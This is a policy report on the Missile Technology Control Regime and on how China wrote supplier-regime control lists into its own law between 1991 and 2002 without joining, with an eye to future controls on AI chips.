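# Following export control lists without joining the regime: China's record and what it suggests for AI controls

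## What does it mean to follow a supplier regime's rules without joining it?

A supplier regime is an informal group of exporting states that agree on a list of sensitive goods and on how to treat requests to buy them. There are four such regimes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear material, reactors, the equipment for making them, and related dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Australia Group covers chemicals, pathogens and equipment that could go into chemical or biological weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a broad range of general dual-use technology, including electronics and computers. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles, drones, and the parts and know-how for building them.

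None of the four regimes rests on a treaty. Members make decisions by consensus, and each carries them out through its own law. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) noted in its 2018 yearbook that a growing number of non-members apply the regimes' lists and standards. The most important non-member here is China, which wrote such lists into its own law between 1997 and 2002 while staying out of the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement. If the United States and its allies one day run a similar group for advanced AI chips and models, with China again outside, the question will be whether a rival state might follow that group's controls in the same way, and how valuable that would be.

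The MTCR is the best regime for studying what following the rules involves, because its members publish both their list and their rules, and since 2014 they have had an official procedure for non-members who want to adopt them.

### The MTCR's list and its guidelines

The G7 countries negotiated the MTCR in secret and announced it in April 1987. Alberque and Wright (2021), in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, trace it to alarm over missile programmes in countries such as Argentina, India and Pakistan, and over known or suspected sales of nuclear-capable missiles by the Soviet Union and China. The founders set the benchmark at a missile that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, roughly the performance of the Soviet-designed Scud, which then seemed to mark the technological threshold for delivering a nuclear warhead. In 1992 the members widened the regime's aim to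 cover chemical and biological weapons. It now has 35 members, the latest being India, which joined in 2016.

The arrangement rests on two documents. One is the control list, the MTCR Annex, which has two parts:

- **Category I** holds complete rockets and drones that reach the 500-kilogram, 300-kilometre threshold, their major subsystems (stages, engines, guidance sets, re-entry vehicles) and the production facilities for them. Space launchers count too.
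- **Category II** holds the less sensitive and dual-use items: propellants, structural materials, navigation instruments, test equipment. It also takes in complete missiles that reach 300 kilometres with a smaller payload.

Each entry has technical parameters, so a firm or customs officer can tell whether it covers an item. In 2006 the U.S. Department of Commerce counted about 120 entries on its own control list that were subject to missile controls.

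The other document, the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, sets the rules for deciding on a licence. A government must approach any Category I request with a strong presumption of denial, whatever the buyer wants the item for. It may approve one only on rare occasions, after the buyer's government has given binding assurances that it will use the item only for the stated purpose, will not modify or copy it without consent and will not pass it on. The exporting government must also take responsibility for making sure that the item is used only as stated. Under the guidelines, members do not export production facilities at all.

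Officials have more discretion over Category II items and judge each request on its merits, considering the buyer's missile and space programmes, the likely end use and the risk that the item could reach terrorists. But the strong presumption of denial still applies to any listed item, and to any missile, listed or not, if the exporting government believes it is meant for delivering weapons of mass destruction.

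In 2003 the members added a catch-all control, a rule that lets a government stop an unlisted export because of its intended use. A firm needs a licence for an unlisted item if its government has warned it that the item may be for such a delivery system. A firm that knows this without being warned must tell the government, which then decides whether to require a licence. Without this rule, a buyer could avoid the controls by ordering parts that fall just short of the listed parameters.

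MTCR members have a great deal of freedom. Under the guidelines, the decision to export is each government's "sole and sovereign judgement". The regime has no compliance or verification provisions, and members who doubt one another's conduct take it up bilaterally. The United States has used this freedom openly. According to Alberque and Wright, it proposed looser treatment for drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour, failed to get consensus, and went ahead alone. In January 2025 President Biden signed a memorandum that, according to Crowell & Moring's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, gave American officials more flexibility over certain Category I military exports. Comparisons between an outsider and "the MTCR standard" should account for the latitude that members allow themselves.

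### Four things an outsider can take on separately

Adhering to the MTCR involves four commitments: adopting its control list, adopting its decision rule, enforcing both at home, and cooperating with its members. A state can make some of these commitments without the others.

Anyone can download the MTCR Annex, and *Missile Technology Control Regime*, the MTCR's brochure for non-members, directs readers to a public handbook, in several languages, that explains what the listed items are, what they do and what they look like. A ministry can copy the entries into national regulations without permission. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) obliges every state to have effective export controls, and copying the Annex is a ready-made way to start. The ministry then has to keep its copy up to date, because the members amend the original. But a control list determines only who must apply for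 a licence. A state could copy the Annex exactly, approve every foreign request for a rocket engine, and still be applying its list correctly.

The decision rule leads a state to refuse licences, so adopting it means giving up sales, including nearly all sales of Category I items. The rule is also harder for outsiders to observe than a list, because published regulations show which goods need a licence, but the record of applications granted and refused usually stays inside the ministry. A state can also adopt only part of the guidelines, by agreeing to weigh each case without presuming denial.

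Enforcement at home requires licensing officers who understand the goods, customs officers who can find them, and prosecutors willing to take their own country's firms to court. According to MTCR's *Membership*, members considering an applicant tend to ask whether it has a legally based control system that it administers and enforces effectively. The work is harder than checking crates at a port. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) reports that the members' licensing and enforcement experts meet to discuss topics such as goods in transit, second-hand equipment and "intangible" transfers, which are exports of knowledge rather than objects. A country outside the regime can do all of this alone if it has the money and the will.

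An outsider cannot, however, reproduce the members' cooperation alone. Suppose a member refuses to license navigation instruments for a buyer it suspects of building missiles. It notifies the others through a protected database that the French foreign ministry runs as the regime's point of contact. If the buyer then tries a supplier in a second member country, officials there can see the refusal, and under the regime's "no-undercut" policy they must consult the first government before they consider the sale. Members also use the database to warn one another about missile programmes of concern and attempted illicit purchases, and some brief the others at meetings using highly classified intelligence.

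If the buyer turns to a supplier outside the regime, the supplier's government will have seen no notice of the refusal. It may be willing to respect other countries' refusals and still approve the sale, because nobody has told it about this one. The guidelines provide for exchanging relevant information "with other governments applying the same Guidelines", a phrase that does not limit the exchange to members. In practice, though, the channel for sharing this information is open only to members, and an outsider has to rely on whatever individual governments choose to pass on.

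### The 2014 procedure

The regime has long welcomed adherence to its guidelines by all states, and several governments, including China's, pledged in the early 1990s to observe them. For its first 27 years, though, the regime had no official procedure for such pledges. Its members created one at their October 2014 plenary in Oslo.

A state can follow the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) without joining it. Under the regime's *Public Statement from the Plenary Meeting of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (2014), the state writes to the point of contact in Paris and declares a political commitment to control every item on the MTCR Annex according to the guidelines, including any later changes to either. Roald Næss, then the regime's chair, explained in *Statement by the MTCR Chair* (2015) that adherence is unilateral, does not need the members' acceptance, and takes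 effect automatically when the letter arrives. It has no connection with membership. States could also promise less, since the 2014 statement encouraged non-members to apply the list and guidelines "to any extent" and to inform the point of contact.

No one decides whether to accept the letter, so no one examines the government's export controls at this stage. The letter is evidence that the government will commit itself publicly, but weak evidence of how well its customs service works.

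Under the clause on later changes, a formal adherent accepts in advance amendments to the Annex on which it has no vote, whereas any member can block an amendment because amendments need consensus. This is a small concession for a country with few firms in the missile business. A large exporter, however, would be letting a group that excludes it decide, year by year, which of its goods need a licence and which it should presumptively refuse to sell. The commitment is political, not legal, so the exporter could stop honouring it at any time, but doing so would break a written promise.

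Four states have sent the letter. Estonia and Latvia did so in the procedure's first year and Kazakhstan in 2018–19. Cyprus came later. The message MTCR members adopted in 2022 for the regime's 35th anniversary named only the other three. All four have had reason to doubt that they would be admitted as members. Türkiye has blocked Cyprus for years. Estonia and Latvia belong to the European Union and NATO, and Russia has refused to approve applicants from either body since 2004. Several members, including the United States, have opposed Kazakhstan's application.

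China is not on the list, and neither are the other missile suppliers that Brockmann and colleagues name as outsiders to the regime: Iran, Israel, Libya and North Korea. China has never turned its earlier pledge into a letter, and the members have never approved its 2004 membership application. The procedure has so far attracted none of the exporters whose restraint would make the most difference.

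Writers use different terms for states that follow a regime's rules without joining it. Alberque and Wright call China and Israel "self-adherents". The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, counts Israel, North Macedonia, Romania and Slovakia as less formal adherents and says only that China has agreed to apply the guidelines. It is clearer to reserve "formal adherent" for a state that has sent the letter, and to use "outside adherence" when any non-member follows the list, the guidelines or both. Formal status is a poor guide to the quality of a state's controls. Brockmann and colleagues mention Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as states whose control systems already apply the guidelines, though none of the three is a formal adherent.

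### What members receive and adherents do not

Formal adherents do get something for their letter, though much less than members get.

| | Members | Formal adherents |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the list | Decide by consensus, so each has a veto | May propose changes, without a vote |
| Other members' licence refusals | Receive notices and consult before approving the same sale | Receive no notices through the regime |
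| Intelligence on missile programmes and illicit buyers | Exchange it, some of it highly classified | Take no part in the exchange |
| Expert presentations on licensing and enforcement | Attend the meetings | Receive those that the members agree to share |
| Good-practice documents | Receive them | Had no access as of 2022 |
| Controlled goods from members | No entitlement, though exporters take membership into account | No entitlement |

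Adherents also receive briefings on changes to the Annex at technical outreach meetings. The members held the first in 2009, with fifteen non-member countries, and others in 2014, 2016 and 2018. Applicants and other interested states attend as well.

A notice by Murphy (2017) on the regime's website illustrates what the status amounted to in an ordinary year. In December 2016 the chair, Ham Sang-wook, contacted the Estonian and Latvian representatives alongside a Wassenaar Arrangement meeting in Vienna. He updated them on the latest plenary and gave them the current Annex and some enforcement presentations that the presenting members had agreed to release. The Annex was already public, but an ordinary outsider could not have had the presentations.

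Brockmann and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why so few states have used the adherence procedure. They report concerns that adherence is "second class membership" and that adherents might never be admitted as full members. They have also found, in their own training work, that officials from many non-member states do not know what adherence offers. Four cases are too few to tell how much each reason counts.

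The complaint is a fair description of the benefits, and the members would have trouble answering it fully because of how they designed the procedure. Any state can become a formal adherent by sending a letter, and the members cannot turn it down. If adherents received refusal notices and intelligence briefings, a government that was itself buying missile parts illicitly could write to Paris and start reading them. Alberque and Wright make a related point in favour of a small membership, which they think lets the expert groups work at the highest level of detail.

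The members could safely share material that contains no secrets. Brockmann and colleagues recommend holding yearly outreach meetings, giving more of the enforcement presentations, and publishing the good-practice documents or at least releasing them to adherents. The Wassenaar Arrangement already publishes its best-practice guidelines alongside its control lists. Steps like these would help a willing outsider with its control list, licensing decisions and enforcement, but it would still not learn which sales the members had refused.

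## How did China come to copy the lists without joining?

China made its promises about missile exports to the United States, not to the regime's point of contact in Paris, and it usually got something in return. Several times between 1991 and 2002, Washington imposed or threatened a penalty over a Chinese sale, Beijing promised restraint in somewhat more precise terms than before, and Washington withdrew the penalty. China's published control lists came largely out of these bargains.

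The sales had domestic causes. *Chasing the Dragon* (Medeiros 2005), a RAND Corporation study, explains that under Deng Xiaoping's reforms China's nuclear and aerospace industries had to earn much of their own funding, and exports kept their factories open. Most Chinese leaders also thought of non-proliferation as a "rich-man's burden". No licensing law restricted these exports. The government gave a few state trading companies the right to export sensitive goods, and in the 1980s the ministry in charge of the nuclear industry decided for itself what its firms could sell abroad.

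The United States was slow to object. In the late 1980s China sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of about 2,500 km. American officials muted their criticism in those years partly because they valued China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, according to *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1996 Congressional Research Service report. That changed after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, the end of the Cold War, and the discovery after the 1991 Gulf War of how advanced Iraq's secret weapons programmes were.

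### The M-11 and the first pledge

The quarrel centred on the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile that China built mainly for export. In June 1991 the George H. W. Bush administration imposed sanctions on Chinese entities that had supplied Pakistan with technology for the M-11. These restricted American exports of satellites, missile technology and supercomputers (Kan 2004, *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*). Control over satellite exports gave Washington leverage because Chinese companies earned money by launching American satellites on Chinese rockets.

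In November 1991 Chinese officials in Beijing gave Secretary of State James Baker a spoken promise that China would observe the MTCR's guidelines and parameters. Baker told reporters the officials had said the promise would cover the M-11. The Chinese foreign minister reportedly put the pledge in writing on 1 February 1992, in a letter that neither government had made public when the Congressional Research Service reported on it four years later. Washington waived the sanctions on 23 March.

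The bargain lasted only months. On 2 September 1992 Bush announced the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, told the Senate in 1998 that China delivered 34 complete M-11s to Pakistan in November 1992. In January 1993 the MTCR's members wrote the regime's wider aim into revised guidelines, which China did not accept. On 24 August 1993 the Clinton administration determined that China had again transferred M-11 equipment, and it imposed new sanctions.

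The 1993 finding covered only missile components. A finding on whole missiles would have triggered heavier penalties, but the State Department maintained for years that its evidence was not strong enough, even after American intelligence agencies publicly confirmed in September 1999 that Pakistan had M-11s. Critics in Congress accused the administration of stalling. American satellite makers also stood to lose business, so both governments had reasons to prefer a promise over penalties.

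### Trading payload for range

Chinese officials denied breaking their word. *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal 1994) gives the M-11's reported range as 280 km with an 800 kg payload. The MTCR's Category I threshold is 300 km with 500 kg. China argued that a 280 km missile falls short of the threshold, so the regime's rules did not apply to it. American officials answered that the same missile would fly more than 300 km with a 500 kg payload.

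The physics supports the American answer. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends mainly on its speed when the engine stops. Over short distances, and ignoring air resistance, the greatest range is roughly v²/g, where v is that speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 280 km flight therefore requires about 1,660 metres a second and a 300 km flight about 1,720, so the M-11 needed only about 3.5 per cent more speed to reach 300 km. Taking 300 kg off the warhead would increase its speed by comfortably more than that, because the same engine and fuel would have much less weight to accelerate.

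The buyer also chooses the warhead. The MTCR's founders settled on 500 kg because intelligence agencies estimated that a country's first nuclear weapon would weigh at least that much. A customer who bought the M-11 as a conventional missile with an 800 kg warhead and later built a 500 kg nuclear warhead for it would therefore have a missile above the threshold without changing anything else. If exporters could rely on the advertised range, any of them could stay below the threshold by quoting the range with a heavy payload.

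On 4 October 1994 Secretary of State Warren Christopher and Foreign Minister Qian Qichen agreed on a written definition of the missiles to be restricted. The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) explains the agreed test, called "inherent capability", under which a missile counts if it can generate enough energy to carry 500 kg for 300 km, whatever combination of range and payload the maker has demonstrated or advertised. China promised that, once the United States waived the 1993 sanctions, it would not export ground-to-ground missiles that met this test. The United States waived the sanctions on 1 November.

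This promise went further than the MTCR in one respect, because it was a flat ban where the regime has a strong presumption of denial, but it was much narrower in others. *U.S., China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports* (Scherr, 1994) reported that day that Christopher had described a ban on missiles "and their components". The State Department's fact sheet mentions only missiles, and lists a Chinese commitment on other missile-related exports among the aims of later talks. Wolfsthal also noticed that neither Qian nor his aides ever mentioned the M-11 by name. China had accepted the American formula without saying publicly what it implied.

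American officials gave differing accounts of what China had agreed to. In 1996 the State Department described a Chinese commitment to control exports consistently with the MTCR's guidelines and Annex. By 2000, according to a Senate committee report that Kan cites, the department was arguing to Congress that China had accepted the guidelines but not the Annex. If so, China had adopted the guidelines for deciding on exports before the control list, though states usually find the opposite order easier. Neither Chinese exporters nor foreign governments had a published list to consult. Medeiros reports that when American diplomats asked in the mid-1990s to see the internal lists China claimed to use, their Chinese counterparts confirmed that the lists existed but refused to produce them.

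### Ring magnets, reactors and ten chemicals

China's nuclear export rules grew out of a sale worth about $70,000. Between late 1994 and mid-1995, a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation shipped some 5,000 ring magnets to a laboratory in Kahuta, Pakistan, named after A. Q. Khan, then the leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. The magnets fit the bearings of gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium. The laboratory was not subject to international inspection. The *Washington Times* disclosed the sale in February 1996.

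American law pointed towards sanctions, but the administration was split. Kan recounts that the CIA's director thought Chinese officials at some level had probably approved the sale and the defence secretary agreed, while the Commerce and Treasury departments and the trade representative argued that there was no solid proof. Boeing and the reactor builder Westinghouse both had business in China at stake. Christopher had the Export-Import Bank suspend its financing of American deals there for a month. The two governments settled in May: Chinese leaders insisted they had not known of the transfer, Beijing publicly promised not to assist nuclear facilities that lacked international safeguards, and Washington imposed no sanctions.

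The affair also changed minds inside the Chinese bureaucracy. Chinese officials told Medeiros that it showed them how weak their internal controls were and that they needed public rules based on international lists. This account may be self-serving, since officials have an interest in blaming a small export on poor administration rather than a decision from above. But the government did issue a circular in May 1997 and its first public regulations on exports of nuclear equipment and technology that September, with the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) as the baseline.

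Washington had attached a reward to these rules. In 1985 the two countries had concluded an agreement on civil nuclear cooperation, which lay dormant. American officials made nuclear export regulations a condition for putting it into effect. The sequence in the autumn of 1997 was quick:

- On 10 September Premier Li Peng issued the regulations.
- On 16 October China joined the Zangger Committee, an informal group that keeps a list of nuclear exports requiring international safeguards.
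- On 29 October President Jiang Zemin met President Clinton in Washington, and their joint statement, in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-China Summit* (1997), declared that both countries had taken the steps needed to implement the 1985 agreement.

Around the time of the summit, Qian also gave the Americans a confidential letter promising no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. In January 1998 Clinton signed the certifications that brought the 1985 agreement into effect. A Chinese specialist told Medeiros that the government had printed the regulations in the *People's Daily* and a nuclear industry newspaper so that American policymakers would notice them. The White House's *Accomplishments of US-China Summit* (1997) lists China's stronger nuclear controls as one of the results.

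China copied more of the lists around the next summit. On 17 June 1998, days before Clinton arrived in Beijing, it issued regulations on dual-use nuclear exports, again based on the NSG's list. At the summit, it agreed to add ten chemicals from the Australia Group's control list to its own. It still did not join the group, which Chinese officials had criticised for years as a discriminatory cartel of suppliers.

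### Satellites for a control list

Missiles remained the gap in China's controls. Pakistan was building a factory that, according to press accounts of American intelligence, used Chinese blueprints and equipment, and the 1994 promise did not clearly cover such help. In February 2000 the Clinton administration stopped processing licences for launching American satellites on Chinese rockets. It also delayed talks to replace the 1995 commercial launch agreement, which was due to expire in 2001. The American officials Gary Samore and Robert Einhorn then negotiated for months over which items China would control and how. Clinton and Jiang approved the result at a summit in Brunei that November.

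China's foreign ministry published its commitments on 21 November 2000. In the text, printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000), China said it had no intention of helping any country "in any way" to develop ballistic missiles that can deliver nuclear weapons. It defined these missiles by the MTCR's threshold without naming the regime. China also promised to publish a comprehensive list of missile-related and dual-use items, require a licence for each export on it, and consider the end use, the end user and the risk of diversion. These commitments went well beyond China's 1994 commitment because they covered components and technology.

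Less than an hour later, the State Department announced its side of the deal. It now determined that Chinese entities had transferred Category I and Category II items to Pakistan and Category II items to Iran, but it waived the penalties for all of these transfers. Washington instead imposed sanctions on the Pakistani and Iranian buyers, which had little economic effect because both countries were already under sanctions. Licences for satellite launches would also resume.

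*China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic 2000) reports possible reasons why Beijing agreed when it did. One American official thought Beijing was partly thanking the administration for persuading Congress that autumn to grant China permanent normal trade relations. Beijing may also have wanted to head off a bill by Senator Fred Thompson that would have made sanctions mandatory for certain arms exports. Both explanations are guesses, but they fit a government that was weighing its whole relationship with Washington and not only its missile trade.

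China took another 21 months to issue the promised list. On 1 September 2001, the new Bush administration penalised a Chinese company for missile sales to Pakistan, which again blocked satellite exports. Premier Zhu Rongji signed the missile regulations on 22 August 2002. The official news agency released them on 25 August, the day Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage reached Beijing to prepare for Jiang's October visit to the United States (Gordon 2002, *China Issues Missile Export Controls*). Regulations on dual-use biological exports followed on 14 October, eleven days before Jiang met George W. Bush.

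Liu Jieyi, the official who presented the missile rules to the press, denied that their timing was connected to a summit. In *Briefing by Director General Liu Jieyi on New Export Controls for Missiles* (Liu, 2002), he said the government issued them on 22 August because they were ready that day. This is hard to believe, because so many earlier texts had appeared just before a summit. He attributed the delay since 2000 to the technical detail of the list, which is plausible, because a missile control list runs to many pages of engineering parameters.

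### The price Beijing put on Taiwan

Throughout these years Chinese negotiators linked missile exports to American arms sales to Taiwan. They based this on a joint communiqué of August 1982, in which the United States said that its arms sales to Taiwan would not exceed the level of recent years in quality or quantity and that it intended to reduce them gradually. Beijing saw the F-16 sale of 1992 as a breach. It suspended its part in talks among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council on restraining arms sales to the Middle East, and it refused to discuss its dealings with Pakistan unless Washington reversed the sale.

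Wolfsthal suspected that China transferred M-11s to Pakistan partly in retaliation for the F-16 sale, to press Washington to cancel it. The timing of the November 1992 delivery, two months after Bush announced the sale, is consistent with this. But the Bush administration had already imposed sanctions over M-11 technology in June 1991, more than a year before the F-16 decision, so retaliation cannot explain how the trade began.

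China's grievance had some substance apart from Taiwan. The MTCR does not cover manned aircraft, and China, whose air force flew mostly ageing copies of Soviet designs, worried far more about its neighbours' fighters than about their missiles. The United States was a leading exporter of fighters. Wolfsthal criticised China's record but also called the American position a double standard. He proposed limiting aircraft sales to the region in exchange for a firm Chinese commitment on missiles, but Washington never made that trade.

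The linkage mainly slowed the missile rules. Medeiros ties China's long refusal to issue them closely to Taiwan, yet China issued its chemical and nuclear regulations between 1995 and 1998 while the arms sales went on. When the director of the American arms control agency visited Beijing in October 1996, his hosts raised Taiwan several times (Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, *Transcript*, 1996), but they still published the nuclear rules eleven months later. By 2002 China had issued the missile rules too, without a concession on Taiwan. Asked whether he expected Washington to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan in return, Liu answered only that there should be no such sales.

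### Four explanations against the dates

American pressure and reward best fit the timing of China's steps. The United States waived sanctions within weeks of China putting its pledges of 1991–92 and 1994 in writing, and on the same day as its pledge of 2000. The nuclear regulations were an explicit condition for a cooperation agreement, and other texts appeared just before a summit. Pressure also accounts for the content of some steps, since only the United States was asking China to control those ten chemicals on that date.

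American pressure and incentives do not explain everything. China issued its first chemical regulations in December 1995 with no American waiver or summit attached. In August 2002 it published the missile list without waiting for the United States to lift sanctions that blocked satellite exports, though it was nearly two years late on a promise for which it had already received one concession. Pressure also worked badly when American policy on Taiwan worked against it. Pressure and incentives seem to have shaped the timing of China's actions more than Chinese officials' beliefs about missiles.

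Medeiros puts weight on a less obvious factor, how specific China's treaty duties were. The more exactly a treaty spelled out export controls, the faster China wrote them into law. The dates bear him out:

| Field | China's commitment | What the commitment specifies about exports | First public regulations on the sensitive exports in question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, January 1993 | Detailed schedules of chemicals to control | December 1995 | About 3 years |
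| Nuclear | Joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, March 1992 | Safeguards on exports, but no duty to issue regulations | September 1997 | 5½ years |
| Missile | Pledge to the United States, February 1992; no treaty exists | Nothing binding in law | August 2002 | 10½ years |
| Biological (dual-use) | Joined the Biological Weapons Convention, 1984 | A ban on transfers for weapons, without a list of goods | October 2002 | About 18 years |

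There are only four cases, and China's security concerns varied along with its treaty duties. Chinese officials had come to see the spread of nuclear and chemical weapons as a danger to China itself but did not feel the same about missiles, so a security explanation predicts nearly the same order of adoption. Treaties also don't account for everything China adopted. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not require controls on the ten Australia Group chemicals, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require the NSG's dual-use list. Treaty duties explain why Beijing moved early on chemicals, but not why it adopted lists that went beyond any treaty.

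Concern for image is the hardest of the four to test, because the audience that mattered most was usually the American government. There are signs of it. Premier Li Peng announced in August 1991 that his government would sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in principle, while Western governments were shunning China over Tiananmen and criticising its nuclear exports. Publishing the nuclear rules in the *People's Daily* was plainly for show. But a government acting mainly for its reputation would have publicised its missile pledge, whereas China kept the 1992 letter private and left the MTCR out of its first arms control white paper in 1995.

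In November 2002, 93 countries signed a voluntary code against missile proliferation at The Hague. Signing would have been an easy way for China to look responsible, and it had issued its own missile regulations three months before, but it did not sign. *The Hague Code of Conduct and China* (Bondaz, Liu and Maitre, 2021) traces the refusal largely to the code's demand that countries be open about their own missiles, which Beijing wanted to keep secret. This suggests that China cared about its image, but not enough to give up military secrecy.

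The last explanation is that China's view of its own security changed. In the early 1990s it had little reason to care about missile sales. As Wolfsthal observed, several states could already hit China with missiles, China had no plans to station troops in the distant regions where missiles were spreading, and its own modernisation depended on buying missile technology from Russia and Ukraine. The drawbacks of nuclear exports were more visible. When India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, it cited China's nuclear ties to Pakistan as a reason.

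Medeiros thinks the shift in Chinese views sped up after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that by 2005 officials hardly disputed that stopping the spread of nuclear and chemical weapons served China's interests. That timing fits the regulations of 2002 but not the pledge of November 2000, which already contained most of what the missile regulations later put into law. American bargaining better explains why Beijing made the pledge, though a changed view of security may help explain why it finally kept it.

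### Why not simply join?

In the 1990s Chinese officials gave a principled reason for staying outside the supplier regimes whose lists China copied. They argued that the regimes lacked an international mandate because a few exporting countries had set them up without a treaty or a United Nations vote, and then decided what everyone else could buy. Developing countries had made the same complaint about cartels for years. The complaint had some basis, since Brockmann and colleagues point out that no treaty on missiles gives the MTCR a mandate of the kind that exists for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

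Resentment also played a part. One Chinese complaint was that the MTCR's founders had not invited China to help write the guidelines. Yanping Chen argued that Chinese participation would have settled disputes over definitions, such as the one about the M-11, at the start. In a 1994 rebuttal, Wolfsthal replied that several other governments that had no part in the founding complied fully, and he doubted that Chinese participation would have changed the threshold. Neither reply addresses the point that a government will defend rules it helped write more readily than rules written by others.

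Writing the lists into national law avoided this difficulty. China could control the same goods as the regimes' members and describe the controls as its own policy, which it could amend without asking anyone. In November 2000 a Chinese embassy spokesman told Scoblic that China had not joined the MTCR because it saw no "rush" and had not been involved in creating the regime. In 2002 Liu called the MTCR Annex "of reference value" and added that an effective regime had to be "universal and non-discriminatory", which the MTCR was not yet. He also denied that joining had much bearing on how strict China's controls were.

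It is unclear how far China stayed outside the MTCR on principle and how far it did so to bargain. Jiang had said after the 1998 summit that China would "actively consider joining", and American officials wanted it to. While it remained outside, Beijing could offer Washington each further step towards the regime in return for concessions.

### The two applications of 2004

In 2004 China put its objection aside and applied to two of the groups it had criticised. The NSG admitted it that year. The Bush administration had decided to support the application despite the concerns of members of Congress, who questioned officials about it at a House hearing on 18 May. One concern was a contract that China had signed on 5 May to build a second power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan. The NSG's rules allow members to sell reactors only to countries that accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities,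 which Pakistan did not. The contract was exempt because China had signed it a few weeks before joining.

China said in June 2004 that it was willing to join the MTCR, but its attempt failed later that year. Admission requires consensus, so a single government could have blocked it, and members keep their deliberations confidential. The United States had the clearest grounds to object. In September 2003 it had sanctioned NORINCO, a large state-owned arms manufacturer, for missile proliferation, and those sanctions were still in force when China's application came up. By December 2004 the Bush administration had sanctioned Chinese entities 13 times for transfers related to missiles and chemical weapons. Medeiros, writing in 2005, found only two cases in which China had publicly punished a firm for breaking its export rules.

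Admitting China to the MTCR would also have had drawbacks for the United States. American missile-sanctions law makes exceptions for countries that adhere to the MTCR, so admission could have weakened the sanctions that had produced most of China's promises. It would also have given Beijing access to the intelligence that members share on illicit buyers, whose suppliers included companies Washington was penalising. No comparable series of recent penalties for nuclear sales hindered China's entry to the NSG. An American official told Congress in May 2004 that most of that April's sanctions over Iran concerned non-nuclear goods.

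China did not drop its argument about legitimacy while it was applying. In October 2004, explaining its position on the Hague code to the United Nations, it called for non-proliferation work with "universal participation" and a full role for the UN. China had begun that year seeking entry to two closed groups, and by the end of it had joined the one for nuclear goods but not the one for missiles, the MTCR, whose list was already in Chinese law.

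## What did the regulations of 1997–2002 copy, and what did they leave out?

By the end of 2002 China had published export rules for almost everything the four supplier regimes cover. Most of the rules came with a control list, and most of those lists were modeled on foreign ones.

| Goods | Chinese rules | Foreign list behind them | How close the match was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals for weapons | December 1995, with detailed rules in March 1997 | Schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention (a treaty, not a regime) | All the treaty's chemicals |
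| Other dual-use chemicals | June 1998 and 2002 | Australia Group | Ten chemicals in 1998; dozens more in 2002, with related equipment |
| Nuclear materials and equipment | September 1997, revised 2001 | Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), main list | Virtually the same |
| Nuclear dual-use items | June 1998 | NSG, dual-use list | Identical |
| Conventional arms | October 1997 | None | The rules had no list |
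| Conventional arms, revised | 2002 | Wassenaar Arrangement | Took in the arms list, left out the dual-use list |
| Missiles and related items | 22 August 2002 | MTCR Annex | Most entries, with gaps, additions and changed thresholds |
| Biological dual-use items | 14 October 2002 | Australia Group's field | A detailed list, though covering the same field does not prove copying |

The assessments of the nuclear lists come from Medeiros's 2005 study of the system. Although the lists matched, China's rule on reactor sales was narrower than the NSG's. The NSG requires inspections at all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, whereas a Chinese circular of May 1997 banned supplies only to individual facilities without inspection. A Chinese firm could therefore equip an inspected reactor in a country such as Pakistan, which kept its other sites closed to inspectors. China went further than the NSG in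 its 1998 rules on nuclear dual-use goods. These included a catch-all control that let the government stop any export, listed or not, and did not specify what had to trigger it.

China expanded its chemical controls in stages. The office set up to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention handled the treaty's chemicals and the ten that China added in 1998, while the trade ministry handled all those added in 2002. The office a firm applied to therefore depended partly on when China began controlling the chemical.

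The 1997 arms rules were the weakest of the set. They had no list of controlled products, so neither firms nor officials could look up whether a product counted as military. Medeiros reports that Chinese arms exporters exploited weaknesses in the rules. The 2002 revision added a list.

### The list China did not copy

The Wassenaar Arrangement keeps one list for arms and a separate one for general dual-use technology. According to Medeiros, China's 2002 arms list incorporated only the first.

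Nothing else in Chinese law filled the gap. In August 2002 Liu, the foreign ministry official who presented the missile rules, told reporters that the finished system would cover nuclear, biological and chemical items, missiles and all types of arms. He did not mention general dual-use technology. The missile list does include some dual-use goods, because missiles contain computers and navigation instruments. But it covers a computer only if it can run continuously from below −45 °C to above +55 °C, or if it is ruggedised or hardened against radiation. The list sets no limit on speed, so a firm could have exported even the fastest computer in China without a licence under this list if the machine met none of those conditions.

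In 2005 no Chinese list matched Wassenaar's dual-use list, the one closest in subject to today's controls on AI chips. The simplest explanation may be that China's other lists came out of bargains with the United States over nuclear goods, chemicals and missiles.

### How the missile decree works

The missile regulations, State Council Decree 361, consist of 24 articles and a two-part control list. The China Atomic Energy Authority (CAEA) publishes both in English as *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Export Control of Missiles*. Article 2 counts gifts, exhibitions, scientific cooperation, assistance and services as exports, as well as sales, so a Chinese engineer who helped a foreign missile factory would need a licence, as would a firm shipping parts.

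Article 5 then applies the arms export rules to Part I of the list, which covers complete missiles, their main subsystems and some other goods with an obvious military use. The trade ministry handles the dual-use goods in Part II. If the buyer wants a Part II item for a military purpose, the arms export rules apply instead.

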